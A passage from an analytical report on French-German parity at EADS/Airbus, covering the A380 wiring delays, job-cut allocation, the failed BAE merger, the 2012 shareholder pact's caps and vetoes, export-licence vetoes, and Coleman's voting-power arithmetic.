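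Much of this fight was between Frenchmen. Managers from Lagardère's Matra competed with those from Aerospatiale, and Forgeard was trying to take Camus's job. Lagardère told the Senate that Forgeard had stopped paying attention to the A380 and was lobbying French ministries for the promotion.

France and Germany disagreed over Thales, the French defence electronics group. The German partner in EADS refused to let EADS take over Thales, fearing too much French influence. In April 2006 the French government backed a different deal, in which Thales acquired the satellite business of Alcatel, a French telecoms company. This gave EADS's space division a strong new competitor.

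On 13 June 2006 EADS announced a serious delay to the A380, and its shares fell 26% the next day. The French prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, raised the question of changing the shareholder pact. According to DW, Matthias Wissmann, a senior German parliamentarian, replied that this was the worst possible time to discuss it. The pact stayed as it was. On 2 July EADS removed Forgeard and Humbert, so each country lost a senior manager. Louis Gallois, a former head of the French railways, took Forgeard's post, and Christian Streiff, an outsider from the building materials industry, took over Airbus.

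### Why the A380's wires did not fit

Airbus made the A380 in sections at several sites and joined them in Toulouse. The front and rear fuselage sections came from Hamburg with much of their electrical wiring already in place. The wires run in harnesses, which are bundles that workers cut and shape in advance to fit a fixed route. Each aircraft had about 530 kilometres of wiring, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. Le Grand (2006), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution (n° 66, 2006-2007)*, judged the wiring system twice as complex as that of the largest earlier Airbus. The designers had also reduced the space for wiring to make passengers more comfortable, which left little room to adjust a harness that did not fit.

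Engineers were supposed to plan the wiring routes in a 3D digital model of the aircraft, so that when flight tests led to a structural change, they could reroute the wires before anyone cut them. But Hamburg and Toulouse used different design software. A source quoted by Behrens and Clouet said that the German side had always resisted CATIA, the French system.

Engineers in Hamburg started using the three-dimensional model late and were still learning it. They could not keep up with the frequent design changes, so their drawings no longer matched the aircraft being built in Toulouse. If a bracket had moved a few centimetres, for example, a harness cut for the old route might not reach its connector. Workers in Toulouse discovered the faults only when they tried to join the sections.

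Airbus had to take some aircraft apart and rewire them by hand. It planned to design the wiring harnesses individually for the first 26 aircraft while training the Hamburg engineers on the software that Toulouse used. The assembly instructions existed only in German, so about 2,000 German technicians went to Toulouse to work alongside 900 French colleagues. The Germans earned much more than the French, who blamed them for the problems. This stopgap lasted from 2006 to 2008.

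Le Grand and Ries reproduce successive delivery schedules from the French civil aviation authority:

| Planned A380 deliveries | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 20 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 32 |
| Revised June 2005 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| Revised October 2006 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 45 |

Airbus had originally planned to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009. By October 2006 it expected to deliver 39.

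The company's cost estimate rose just as quickly. In June 2006, EADS estimated that it would lose about €500 million a year in operating profit from 2007 to 2010 (*Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule*, 2006). In October it added €2.8 billion for cost overruns and compensation to airlines, bringing the total to €4.8 billion (Harrison, *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs*, 2006). That total was about twice Airbus's operating profit for 2005. EADS also raised its estimate of the A380 sales needed to break even from 250 to 420. Airbus delivered 251 before it ended production in 2021.

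### Power8: dividing the job losses

In October 2006 Streiff announced Power8, a plan to save at least €2 billion a year from 2010. Airbus said the savings were needed because of the cost of the A380 delay and the weak dollar. Le Grand thought the dollar mattered far more, because Airbus sold its aircraft in dollars but paid about half its costs in euros. The dollar had lost about 40% of its value against the euro since the A380's launch, so Airbus would probably have needed deep cuts even if the aircraft had been on time.

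Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, estimated that Airbus needed to shed seven of its 16 European plants, according to FlightGlobal, but France and Germany could not agree on which ones to close. Streiff wanted the authority to decide for himself, but the EADS board had to approve his plans, and either bloc could stop them there. He resigned after about 100 days in the job, less than a week after announcing the latest delay. Gallois took over Airbus while remaining co-chief executive of EADS. According to *Airbus: Pitfalls of economic nationalism* (2006), an article in the industry newsletter Aviation Strategy, the company delayed appointing his French deputy, Fabrice Brégier, until it had found a senior German to balance the appointment.

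Gallois promised to share the burden between the countries. The detailed plan of February 2007 cut 10,000 jobs over four years without compulsory redundancies. The table compares the cuts with the approximate number of Airbus employees in each country, using figures from Le Grand and Ries.

| | Airbus employees | Jobs to go | Jobs to go per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, including the Toulouse head office | 21,650 | 4,300 | 20 |
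| Germany | 21,350 | 3,700 | 17 |
| Britain | 9,500 | 1,600 | 17 |
| Spain | 3,000 | 400 | 13 |

The ratios are rough, because half the jobs belonged to temporary workers and subcontractors, whom the employee figures appear to leave out, but they still show how evenly the cuts fell on the two main partners. Excluding the head office, which served all four countries, France was to lose 3,200 jobs, fewer than Germany. Airbus also divided future work. Toulouse received the only assembly line for the A350, a new long-haul aircraft, and Hamburg was to become the main site for the smaller A320 and its successor.

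In practice, the cuts were spread less evenly. French sites began shedding jobs quickly, while German labour law gave employee representatives more power to slow the process. In November 2008, German unions went on strike and won concessions that management had refused to French unions.

Airbus also failed to sell most of the plants it had put on the market. The German side rejected an American buyer, Spirit AeroSystems, because it feared losing expertise. Other candidates in both countries were too weak financially, and the falling dollar made every sale harder. EADS instead grouped three German plants into one subsidiary and the French plants into another, which kept the balance between the two countries but left EADS with most of the financial risk. It did sell its Laupheim plant in Germany and part of Filton in Britain.

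### July 2007: one chairman and one chief executive

By the summer of 2007 both governments wanted to end the paired leadership. Nicolas Sarkozy, the new French president, had pressed for this on his first visit to Berlin in May. But ending it required one country to give up its chief executive and both blocs to agree.

They settled it by exchanging posts. On 16 July, while Sarkozy and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, were visiting Toulouse, EADS announced that Gallois would become its only chief executive and Rüdiger Grube of Daimler its only chairman. Enders would run Airbus and report to Gallois. Lagardère gave up his post as co-chairman, but Sarkozy said Lagardère could reclaim the chair after five years, HeraldNet reported.

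Daimler and Sogeade also each gave up two board seats to make room for four independent directors. According to EADS's *Changes in management and leadership structure* (2007), the chief executive could now approve investments below €350 million and appoint most of the managers who ran its subsidiaries. The board would decide most matters by simple majority, so neither bloc could hold up routine business. Each kept a veto over major investments, strategic decisions and the choice of the chairman and the heads of EADS and Airbus, which still needed approval from both Sogeade's and Daimler's directors.

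National rivalry continued under the new structure. French unions objected to Enders running Airbus, and one unionist complained that the new management board had six German members and only two French ones, according to DW. EADS kept its two headquarters, in Paris and Munich. In 2008 Gallois had to threaten to resign before the board would accept his plan to reorganise the group. He dropped a proposal to move both headquarters to Toulouse because he expected Germany to refuse.

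In 2012 Enders replaced Gallois as chief executive of EADS, a change that ATW's *EADS/Airbus management changes rooted in 2007 Sarkozy-Merkel deal* traced to the 2007 deal. France and Germany had begun to take turns instead of appointing two people at once, which avoids duplicate posts but still reserves a job for one nationality.

### The BAE Systems merger of 2012

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems disclosed that they were discussing a merger. EADS's shareholders would own 60% of the new company and BAE's 40%. EADS wanted a stronger defence business and better access to the Pentagon, one of BAE's main customers.

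Britain wanted the other governments to limit their influence so that the merged firm could keep the Pentagon's trust. According to *BAE-EADS Merger*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, both boards would proceed only if the state holdings were too small to allow political interference in the company's decisions. Negotiators had in mind stakes of about 9% each for France and Germany. France's 15% of EADS would become 9% of the merged firm, because EADS's shareholders would hold 60% of it. The German government owned almost no EADS shares directly, so it would have had to acquire most of its 9% stake.

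The reports differ on what Germany would have accepted. The Independent's *BAE abandons £28bn EADS merger plans after German opposition* reported that Merkel's government insisted on a 9% stake to match France's. According to a BBC report carried in RNZ's *BAE, EADS call off merger* (2012), Germany opposed the deal altogether. FlightGlobal attributes Merkel's refusal to her fear that France and Britain would dominate the new company and that Germany would lose jobs. Peter Hintze, who coordinated the German government's aerospace policy, campaigned against the merger, warning of job losses as elections approached. French president François Hollande and British prime minister David Cameron backed it.

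On 10 October the companies ended the talks, saying they could not reconcile the interests of the governments involved. The press called this a German veto. The German government's only formal influence was through Daimler, but it could also make the merger politically unworkable, because a defence company needs export licences and orders from its home governments.

The deal might have failed anyway. BAE's largest shareholder opposed it, and many investors in both companies thought it poor value. AINonline's *Political Miscalculation Scuppers EADS-BAE Merger* (2012) also blames the managers for misjudging how governments and shareholders would react. It blames France as well as Germany, because France was unwilling to reduce its stake far enough. The failure helped push the owners towards the settlement of December 2012.

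### Did parity cause the damage?

The managers' explanations need some caution, because most of the managers blamed someone or something else. Forgeard told the Senate in 2007 that mistakes in Hamburg had caused the wiring problem, although he admitted that Airbus's management had underestimated the effects. Lagardère blamed Forgeard. According to Gulf Weekly, Streiff said in interviews after he resigned that the division of production and management between two nationalities was a root cause. He had just lost an argument over how much freedom he would have to change that division. In 2010 Gallois, by then the sole chief executive, described the paired leadership as "a lesson learned".

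The documented causes of the A380 delay were incompatible software, a late start with the digital model, an inexperienced team and managers who did not allow time for learning. French engineers had learned to use the model on an earlier aircraft, but those in Hamburg had not. *Pitfalls of economic nationalism* argues that Hamburg received the work because four governments expected a share of production in return for their loans. The site was new to assembling wide-body aircraft, and the A380 was an especially difficult one to start with.

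Airbus had divided work between countries since the 1970 consortium, which had no paired chief executives, and could have continued to do so under a single French or German chief executive. The effect of this division on the A380 is therefore weak evidence against paired leadership, though it is evidence against letting politics decide who builds what.

Paired leadership may still have made the damage worse by delaying bad news. Before he resigned, Streiff complained of "shadow hierarchies" left over from an unfinished merger, according to FlightGlobal's *Full A380 production will not be achieved until 2010*. A report in the records of the French Assemblée nationale also stated that national chains of command had survived alongside the official one. But these chains had developed within Airbus's national companies, and a single chief executive at EADS would not have removed them automatically.

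Le Grand and Ries found that governance was far from the only cause of the A380's problems, since EADS's other programmes and divisions were doing well under the same leadership. But they also thought the leadership structure was too weak to correct mistakes in time on such a complex project. Their first point is overstated, because Behrens and Clouet describe long delays to the A400M military transport and the NH90 helicopter, though these delays also had other causes, including governments changing their requirements.

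Boeing's experience with the 787 shows that a company can make similar mistakes without state parity. Boeing had one chief executive and no government shareholders. It planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008 but delivered it in September 2011, more than three years late, compared with about a year and a half for the first A380. Like Airbus, Boeing had spread work on a difficult new aircraft across sites that were not ready for it. It had asked suppliers in several countries to design and build large parts of the 787. Some sections arrived unfinished, fasteners ran short, and engineers had to strengthen the joint between the wings and the body.

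Two late aircraft are too small a sample to rule out an effect from parity. When Boeing's factories fell into disorder in 1997 and 1998, the company dismissed the head of its airliner business within four months, and his replacement soon brought production under control. Airbus, by contrast, changed its chief executive twice in 2006 and still could not agree on which plants to close.

Airbus also grew throughout the years of paired leadership. It delivered 434 aircraft in 2006, up from 378 the year before, while EADS's revenue rose from €34.2 billion to €39.4 billion (Airbus (2007)). Airbus supplied 52% of the world's airliners in 2006, compared with 15% in 1990. Parity did not stop it from building and selling aircraft, but strong demand from Asia and low-cost airlines would have helped it under almost any leadership. However, EADS's operating profit fell from €2.9 billion to €399 million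 in 2006, partly because of the A380.

In May 2008, ten months after the reform that ended paired leadership, Airbus changed the A380 delivery schedule again (Airbus (2008)). The sale of the plants also fell through that year. These setbacks suggest that removing the second chief executive did not solve the main production problems, although many of their causes predated the reform.

Academic research has mostly examined how the two management cultures differed. Barmeyer and Mayrhofer's *How has the French context shaped the organization of the Airbus Group?* (2014), a detailed case study, found that the group reflected several features of French organisations, including the importance they attach to strategy. This finding may help explain the mistrust between managers, but the study does not estimate what parity cost, and neither do the French Senate's reports or Behrens and Clouet. Nobody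 has shown how much of the €4.8 billion EADS would have saved with a single chief executive.

The case against balancing is stronger for the deals it stopped than for the A380's wiring problems, because the link to national balance is much clearer. The German side blocked a takeover of Thales and the sale of plants to Spirit, and German opposition ended the BAE merger. The headquarters stayed in separate places because another refusal was expected. The cost of these decisions is uncertain, since a blocked merger may have been a bad one.

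Balancing also had benefits. According to Le Grand and Ries, Daimler agreed to the merger that created EADS only on condition of strict equality, and might otherwise have joined British Aerospace and left France out. They concluded that EADS would probably not have existed without this concession. Comparing EADS with an efficient company under one chief executive therefore ignores the more likely alternative in 2000, which was a French aerospace company competing with a larger Anglo-German one.

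Splitting the job cuts roughly equally between France and Germany also helped make Power8 politically possible. The plan came out during a French presidential campaign in which every candidate defended French jobs. A company led by one country and cutting mainly in the other would have faced much stronger resistance. With the cuts shared, each government could tell its unions that the other country was losing jobs too.

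This defence is stronger for the founding of EADS than for its later years. Le Grand and Ries thought the paired leadership no longer served a purpose by 2007, and noted that the founders had always intended it to be temporary. The owners ended it only after the A380 crisis, and both blocs still had to agree.

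## Caps, ring-fenced subsidiaries and mutual promises: Airbus since 2013

On 5 December 2012, eight weeks after the BAE merger collapsed, EADS, its main shareholders and KfW reached the Multiparty Agreement, which replaced the EADS pact of 2000. The new agreement took effect in the spring of 2013 and ended the owners' right to name directors. In the announcement on Airbus's website, chief executive Tom Enders promised that managers would run operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders".

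The governments still kept some control. EADS's *Registration Document 2012* (2013) describes a new and much narrower shareholder pact, new limits in the articles of association, and separate contracts with France and Germany about sensitive military work.

### Stakes of 12%, 12% and 4%

Only the French, German and Spanish state holding companies belong to the new pact, the Shareholders' Agreement. France and Germany each aim for as close to 12% of the votes as reasonably possible, and Spain aims for 4%.

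In 2012 France held more than 12% of EADS and Germany held less than 12%. The French state owned two thirds of Sogeade, which gave it an economic interest of about 14.8% in EADS. KfW and some other German public investors had built up only 10.2% by January 2013.

EADS planned to raise the German stake to 12% by buying back and cancelling as much as 15% of its own shares. Cancelling 15 of every 100 shares would turn a stake of 10.2 in 100 into 10.2 in 85, which is 12%. But the company's share count has fallen by only about 4%, from 827 million at the end of 2012 to 792 million today. At the end of 2025, France and Germany were each about a percentage point short of 12%, according to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026).

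Together the three states must stay below 30% of the votes, because Dutch law makes anyone who reaches 30%, alone or with allies, offer to buy the whole company. If the states cross the limit, they have 30 days to get back under it. The old pact was exempt from the offer rule because its members already held more than 30% when the law came into force in 2007, but a new group of owners could not rely on that exemption. At the price Lagardère received for its shares in April 2013, buying the other 70% of EADS would have cost more than €20 billion.

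A state that wants to sell must first offer its shares to the other two, in proportion to their holdings, even if it plans to sell on the stock market. If Spain sold its 4%, France and Germany could take half each and remain equal. A German sale would be harder for the others to take up, because France would have the first right to buy most of the shares but would also be expected to keep its stake near 12%. If a government privatises its holding company, the other partners can buy that company out. If France and Germany sell their whole stakes together, Spain may join the sale. Disputes go to arbitration in The Hague under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

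The pact appears to be still in force. Its published summary gives no expiry date. It can lapse for a member whose stake or ownership changes in certain ways, but the three states still own their holding companies and their stakes remain close to the agreed balance.

### The 15% limit on everyone else

The new articles forbid any shareholder to hold more than 15% of the shares or votes, alone or in concert with others. Airbus' *Proposed Articles of Association* (2015), drafted when the company changed its legal form, count a state and any agency it controls as a "person" for this purpose.

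Suppose an investment fund builds up a stake of 18%. As soon as Airbus finds out, it must send the fund a notice to sell the three percentage points above the 15% cap, which immediately lose their votes and dividends. The fund has 14 days to comply. If it doesn't, it loses the votes and dividends on all its shares, and the extra shares go to an independent Dutch foundation. The foundation gives the fund certificates that carry the economic rights but no votes. Until it sells the shares, the foundation must vote them to mirror the other shareholders' votes.

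Shareholders already above 15% when the articles took effect are exempt from the cap. EADS confirmed that the exemption covers the three states acting together, who would otherwise have broken the rule on the first day, and France's holding company by itself. It did not list Germany's holding company, which had only 10.2%. So if the pact had ended, France could have kept more than 15%, but Germany could not have raised its stake above that level.

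A further agreement between the French and German sides deals with this imbalance. A state with an individual exemption loses it if it ends or leaves the pact without good cause. It gets the exemption back if the other state's votes stay below 3% for three months. At its present 11%, France doesn't need the exemption, so losing it would matter only if France wanted a much larger stake.

The limit also does not apply to a bidder who offers to buy the whole company and ends up with at least 80% of it. The three states own about 25.7%, so they can keep any bidder below 80% by refusing to sell. France and Germany together own about 21.6%, so they can do this without Spain, but neither can do it alone.

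### The promise to vote no

Changing the articles takes two thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, or 75% for certain provisions. If someone proposes a change to the articles or to the rules of the board, France and Germany must consult each other. If both agree, all three states vote in favour; otherwise, all three vote against.

A block of shares carries more weight when fewer other shareholders vote. If shareholders cast 75% of all possible votes, a 28% block supplies about 37% of the votes cast, which is more than the third needed to defeat a resolution that requires a two-thirds majority.

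| | Share of all votes | Share of votes cast at 75% turnout | Can stop a change needing two thirds? | Can stop a change needing 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France or Germany alone, at the target | 12% | 16% | No | No |
| France and Germany, at the targets | 24% | 32% | No | Yes |
| All three, at the targets | 28% | 37% | Yes | Yes |
| All three, at present | About 25.7% | 34% | Yes, narrowly | Yes |

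Spain's small stake therefore matters, because France and Germany would fall just short of a third without it. But Spain cannot choose how to vote on these questions. It must vote for a change if France and Germany agree on it, and against the change if they disagree, even if Spain itself supports it. The December 2012 announcement had described a more generous arrangement, in which any of the three countries could require the others to vote no.

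The governments hold a smaller combined stake than they planned. With 28%, they could block a resolution that needs two-thirds of the votes whenever turnout was below 84%. With 25.7%, they can do so only when turnout is below about 77%, so the other shareholders could outvote them at a well-attended meeting. They can still block a change that needs 75% of the votes even if every shareholder votes, though by less than one percentage point.

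The announcement also stated that no shareholder would have a veto at the shareholders' meeting. This is true of the company's own rules, which give every share one vote. But under the pact, either France or Germany can block a change to the articles by disagreeing with the other, even though each has a target stake of only 12%.

The promise does not extend to ordinary business. If a major decision comes to the shareholders and France and Germany cannot agree, each votes as it likes. If the board wanted to make a large cash acquisition and Germany objected, Germany would have about 15% of the votes cast at 75% turnout, well short of the half it would need to block the deal. Under the old pact, either side could have blocked it alone.

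As worded, the draft articles of 2015 would still let either France or Germany stop a merger like the one proposed with BAE if Airbus issued new shares to pay for it. The registration document requires 75% of the votes cast for any share issue worth more than €500 million that the company does not first offer to existing shareholders. The draft articles go further and bar the shareholders' meeting from approving such an issue at all. Airbus would have to amend the articles first, which would trigger the promise to vote no.

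### Directors whom a government may reject

EADS put certain sensitive French military assets into one subsidiary, and a second subsidiary holds German ones. Each of these defence holding companies has three outside directors. EADS chooses them, and the government concerned may approve or reject its choices but may not propose anyone. The directors cannot be employees or managers of the group or have significant professional ties to it, and at least two of the three must meet the standard for independent directors. Directors of the German company may not be civil servants either.

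For each country, two of these three people also sit on the main board of Airbus, so four of its twelve directors are people whom France or Germany has accepted. A government has some influence over the choice because it can keep refusing candidates until it gets one it likes, but it has no right to instruct the director afterwards.

The four directors could not block a board decision even if they voted together. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the most important need eight of the twelve votes, which the other eight directors could supply. To block one of these, the four would need a fifth director, such as the Spanish one. Spain's holding company may nominate one Spanish candidate, whom France and Germany promise to support if the candidate qualifies as independent.

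| Board decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Annual budget, overall strategy, location of major new plants | Simple majority |
| Investments, purchases or sales above €300 million | Simple majority |
| Investments, purchases or sales above €800 million | Eight of twelve |
| Choosing or removing the chair or chief executive | Eight of twelve |
| Starting or ending a strategic alliance | Eight of twelve |
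| Moving the headquarters | Eight of twelve |
| Changing the nationality and residence rules for directors and top managers | Unanimity, with at most one director absent |

The company's published list of the board's powers still includes the €300 million and €800 million thresholds, according to Airbus.

Any one director can block a change to the rules in the last row of the table, which seems to conflict with the company's claim that no director has a veto. In 2013 those rules required seven of the twelve directors, including the chair, to be EU nationals, and at least four of those seven to live in the EU. The chief executive, the finance chief and at least two thirds of the executive committee also had to be EU nationals and residents.

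Under the 2013 rules, the board also had to prefer the best candidate while maintaining the "observed balance" of nationalities among the countries with the main factories. The company thus kept national balance as a principle to apply itself, but no owner had the right to fill a seat. The four-member committee that recommends new directors must include one director accepted by France and one accepted by Germany, but neither may chair it.

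EADS has a good reason to respect these arrangements. If its security agreement with France or Germany ended, that country's government would lose its right to reject directors, but its side would propose two directors itself, and its partners would have to do their best to get them elected.

France, Germany and Spain have unequal protection for their military assets. France and Germany got the same kind of holding company, and France also kept special rights over nuclear missiles. Spain got only a promise from EADS to negotiate a security agreement.

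### France's option on the ballistic missiles

EADS built the ballistic missiles that French submarines carry, so a change in its ownership could put part of France's nuclear deterrent into foreign hands. The Ballistic Missiles Agreement gives France a veto, and then a call option to buy the missile business, in certain circumstances. These include an outsider acquiring more than 15% of EADS and the company considering a sale of the business. France may also oppose any transfer of the missile assets.

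The option covers a gap in the 15% limit. A bidder who wins 80% of Airbus is exempt from the limit and could take control of the company, but France could still take the missile business out of it, even if France owned no Airbus shares. The agreement works like a golden share over that one business and leaves the rest of Airbus open to a sale.

France has similar rights over the air-launched nuclear missiles that MBDA makes. Airbus has since moved its ballistic missile work into ArianeGroup, a joint venture with the French engine maker Safran.

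In 2012 EADS also offered France rights over its stake in Dassault Aviation, which makes French fighter aircraft. EADS would consult the French state before voting at Dassault's shareholder meetings, and France would get the first chance to buy the shares if EADS sold them. While the partners were trying to reduce state control of EADS, France gained a say over another aircraft maker through a separate contract.

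### Vetoes that need no shares

A government can also stop an Airbus sale by refusing an export licence. It needs only jurisdiction over a factory, a component or a design. In 2006 the United States, which owns no part of Airbus, refused to allow American technology in twelve Spanish-built military aircraft to go to Venezuela, and EADS gave up the sale.

Germany has used the same power against much larger deals. Companies in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft, and Airbus owns 46% of the firm that manages the programme. Plants in Germany make the centre of the fuselage, so Germany can block delivery of an aircraft that Britain has sold and intends to assemble itself.

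In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Britain to buy 48 more Eurofighters. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, Germany suspended arms exports to the kingdom and renewed the suspension several times. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, asked Germany to exempt joint programmes. Germany made limited exceptions for existing joint work but still opposed the new sale, partly because of the Saudi role in the war in Yemen. It dropped its opposition only in January 2024, after Saudi forces shot down missiles fired at Israel from Yemen.

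Turkey had a shorter wait. Its government announced in late 2023 that it wanted 40 Eurofighters, and Germany withheld its approval until July 2025. In October 2025 Britain and Turkey signed a contract worth up to £8 billion for 20 aircraft.

The German government changed its mind in both cases for reasons of foreign policy, without gaining or losing any rights at Airbus. Its licensing power was far more useful than its shares, because the pact would not have let it stop a single sale, whereas a licence refusal held up Saudi Arabia's order for more than five years. Airbus took a €221 million charge for 2019 because of suspended export licences to Saudi Arabia.

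A government that uses this power often may lose some of it. Enders complained in 2019 that even a tiny German part in a French helicopter could let Germany block its sale. Airbus reportedly looked at removing German components from the C295, a military transport aircraft assembled in Spain. If manufacturers stop using a country's parts, its government loses its veto and the country loses the jobs making those parts.

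France and Germany have tried to limit such refusals since 1972, when their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, reached an agreement on jointly developed weapons. Under it, neither country would stop the other from exporting them except in rare cases and after consultation. Germany's export policy became stricter, and the agreement did not prevent disputes.

The two governments made a more detailed agreement in October 2019, and Spain joined it in 2021. A partner in a joint government programme may oppose an export only if the export would directly affect its own interests or national security, and it must object within two months. For ordinary supplies between companies, a government must promptly license parts that make up less than 20% of the finished product's value, unless they are on a list of sensitive items. For example, if a French company sells a €10 million vehicle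 containing €1.5 million of German parts, the German share is 15%, so Germany should normally license the parts.

The 20% rule is the stronger of the two because companies can calculate whether they meet it. Under the other rule, a government can object to a joint programme's exports by claiming that its interests are at stake, and its partner would struggle to disprove this. The agreement didn't apply to the Saudi or Turkish Eurofighter deals because Britain, the seller in both, was not a party to it when Germany objected.

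### Chairs and chief executives since 2013

The states' influence over appointments is now informal. In early 2013 the French government reportedly wanted Anne Lauvergeon, a former head of the nuclear company Areva, to chair EADS. Enders resisted, and the board chose Denis Ranque, a former head of Thales. France did not get its reported first choice, but the company still had a French chair and a German chief executive.

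The company reversed that pairing over the next few years. Guillaume Faury, who is French, replaced Enders in April 2019, and René Obermann, a German, replaced Ranque a year later. In the year between, Frenchmen held both posts, which the German side would hardly have accepted under the old system of paired leaders.

The board reappointed Obermann after the annual meeting of April 2024 (Airbus 2024), and shareholders renewed Faury's mandate a year later (Airbus 2025). In April 2026, Airbus announced that Obermann would step down as chair on 1 October and that Amparo Moraleda, the lead independent director, would succeed him. Moraleda is Spanish and had been on the board since 2015. Her appointment leaves no German in the top two posts, although Germany's stake equals France's.

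The choice of a Spanish chair is the best evidence that the 2013 reform changed how Airbus chooses its leaders, because it would have been very unlikely when Daimler and Sogeade had to approve each appointment. Governments may still have expressed preferences in private, and a chair from the third shareholder state is only a small departure from national balance. The whole board has a wider mix of nationalities than before. After the 2026 annual meeting, it had four Germans, three French members, two Britons, a Spaniard, a Dane and a Norwegian.

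### The bribery settlement of 2020

On 31 January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to end investigations by French, British and American authorities. It had used intermediaries to win aircraft orders, and some of them had paid or offered bribes. The British case covered business in five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, and the American case also covered breaches of arms export rules. Airbus had reported itself to the British authorities in 2016, after finding false or missing information about its agents in applications for state export finance.

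The misconduct began under the old pact and continued for a few years under the new one, so its timing does not show that either pact caused it. But government ownership was no substitute for supervision. The French state was a major shareholder throughout, and for most of that time the board included its own directors or directors it had accepted, yet the problem was discovered through checks on export credit paperwork.

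Share ownership also had little to do with who received the money. France collected almost €2.1 billion of the total, Britain nearly €1 billion and the United States about €0.5 billion. The cost fell on all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so France and Germany each bore about €400 million through their 11% stakes. France still came out far ahead, while Germany received nothing from this settlement. Britain owned no shares, so it bore none of this cost. The governments' powers to prosecute had a much larger financial effect than the parity France and Germany had negotiated.

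The investigation also contributed to a change of leadership. In December 2017, while it was under way, Airbus announced that Enders would leave in 2019 and that Fabrice Brégier, the French head of the airliner business and an obvious successor, would leave sooner. Because both men were leaving, the board could pick Faury without first settling a contest between them.

### Jobs, fighters and satellites

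Governments still press Airbus over jobs. In June 2020, after the pandemic had grounded most airliners, the company announced about 15,000 job cuts, including 5,000 in France and 5,100 in Germany, an even closer match than under Power8 in 2007. The French government called the number excessive and pointed to the aid it was giving the industry. The shareholder pact did not require an equal split, but the company had good commercial reasons to stay on good terms with two governments that buy its weapons and help finance its aircraft.

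France and Germany launched a joint fighter programme in 2017, and Spain joined later. The programme shows how the governments' interests as customers can outweigh their interests as owners. Dassault leads work on the aircraft itself, and Airbus is the main German partner. The two companies have quarrelled for years about who should control the design and choose the suppliers. The governments hoped to settle the dispute by the end of 2025 but missed that deadline.

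France owns part of Airbus, but it needs an aircraft that can land on its carrier and deliver its nuclear weapons, and has traditionally relied on Dassault for this. Its stake therefore gives it little reason to take Airbus's side. Germany has the same stake and wants its own industry to keep the ability to design fighters. Neither government can settle the dispute through the Airbus pact, which gives them no power over contracts and does not bind Dassault.

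The companies found it easier to agree on space. Airbus (2025) presented its planned satellite company with Leonardo and Thales as a way to strengthen Europe's "strategic autonomy" and as a trusted partner for national space programmes. Governments will be among its main customers, so they have influence over the venture without any special right at Airbus. Under the board rules, a strategic alliance like this would probably have needed eight votes, so the directors accepted by France and Germany could not have blocked it alone.

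France and Germany hold equal stakes in Airbus, but France would have a larger economic interest in the satellite venture. Airbus would own 35% of the venture, so Germany's 11% of Airbus would give it an interest of just under 4%. France would have the same interest through Airbus and another 8% or so through Thales, of which it owns about a quarter. Italy would have nearly 10% through its 30% of Leonardo. Germany may still be able to protect itself through its orders and its export laws.

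Airbus most clearly disappointed a state shareholder over Atos, a struggling French computer company. Atos makes supercomputers that France uses to simulate nuclear explosions, and the French government wanted them to stay in reliable hands. Airbus considered buying a minority stake in the division that contained this business, but withdrew in March 2023 after the hedge fund TCI, an Airbus investor, objected publicly. It then considered buying a larger part of the business, but withdrew again in March 2024. In 2025 the French state agreed to buy the supercomputer business.

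## How parity and vetoes behave: voting arithmetic and deadlock

URENCO's three governments must all agree before it can export its technology, and France and Germany must agree before they will support a change to Airbus's articles. When owners with such vetoes disagree, nothing changes. How often that happens depends on the number of owners, the voting rule and how much the owners' goals differ.

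### Counting the ways a vote can pass

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, the American sociologist James Coleman (1968) defined a group's "power to act" as the share of all possible patterns of yes and no votes that pass a motion.

Three owners can vote yes or no in eight patterns (2 × 2 × 2). Their power to act is the share of those patterns that pass a motion. Under unanimity only one does, so their power to act is one in eight. Under majority rule four do (one with three yes votes and three with two), so it is one in two. In general, if *n* owners can pass a motion in *w* ways, their power to act is *w*/2ⁿ. For nine owners it is still one in two under majority rule, but one in 512 under unanimity.

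Three owners who need unanimity find it about as hard to pass a motion as the 27 governments in the Council of the European Union do. The Council takes many decisions by a qualified majority of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the population. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) puts the Council's power to act under that rule at 13.2%, close to the three owners' one in eight.

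Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start. The council originally had 11 members and needed seven yes votes to act, including those of all five permanent members. If every member votes yes or no, only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass, or 2.8%. The council later grew to 15 members and needed nine yes votes, which cut the figure to 2.6%, even though the new members had no veto.

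Leech (2002) explains in *The use of Coleman's power indices* that Coleman also measured each member's power separately. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns that would fail if the member switched to no. Its power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would pass if the member switched to yes. For three owners under majority rule, both are one half. Under unanimity, each owner's power to prevent action doubles to one, because it can stop every passing motion, while its power to initiate action falls to one seventh, because it can rescue only one of the seven failing patterns.

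### When owners usually approve

Coleman's measure gives every pattern of votes equal weight. Leech defends this as a way to study a rule by itself, without predicting how anyone will vote. But managers rarely bring owners a proposal that each owner is as likely to reject as to approve.

Suppose each owner approves a proposal with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do. The probability that three owners all approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Under majority rule, the proposal also passes if exactly one owner refuses. That can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, which adds 38 percentage points and brings the total to 90%. The third column of the table gives the same calculation for nine owners.

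| Owners and rule | Power to act | Chance of passing, independent views | Chance of passing, partly shared views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity | 1 in 8 | 51% | 61% |
| Three, majority | 1 in 2 | 90% | 82% |
| Nine, unanimity | 1 in 512 | 13% | 51% |
| Nine, seven votes needed | About 1 in 11 | 74% | 62% |
| Nine, majority | 1 in 2 | 98% | 87% |

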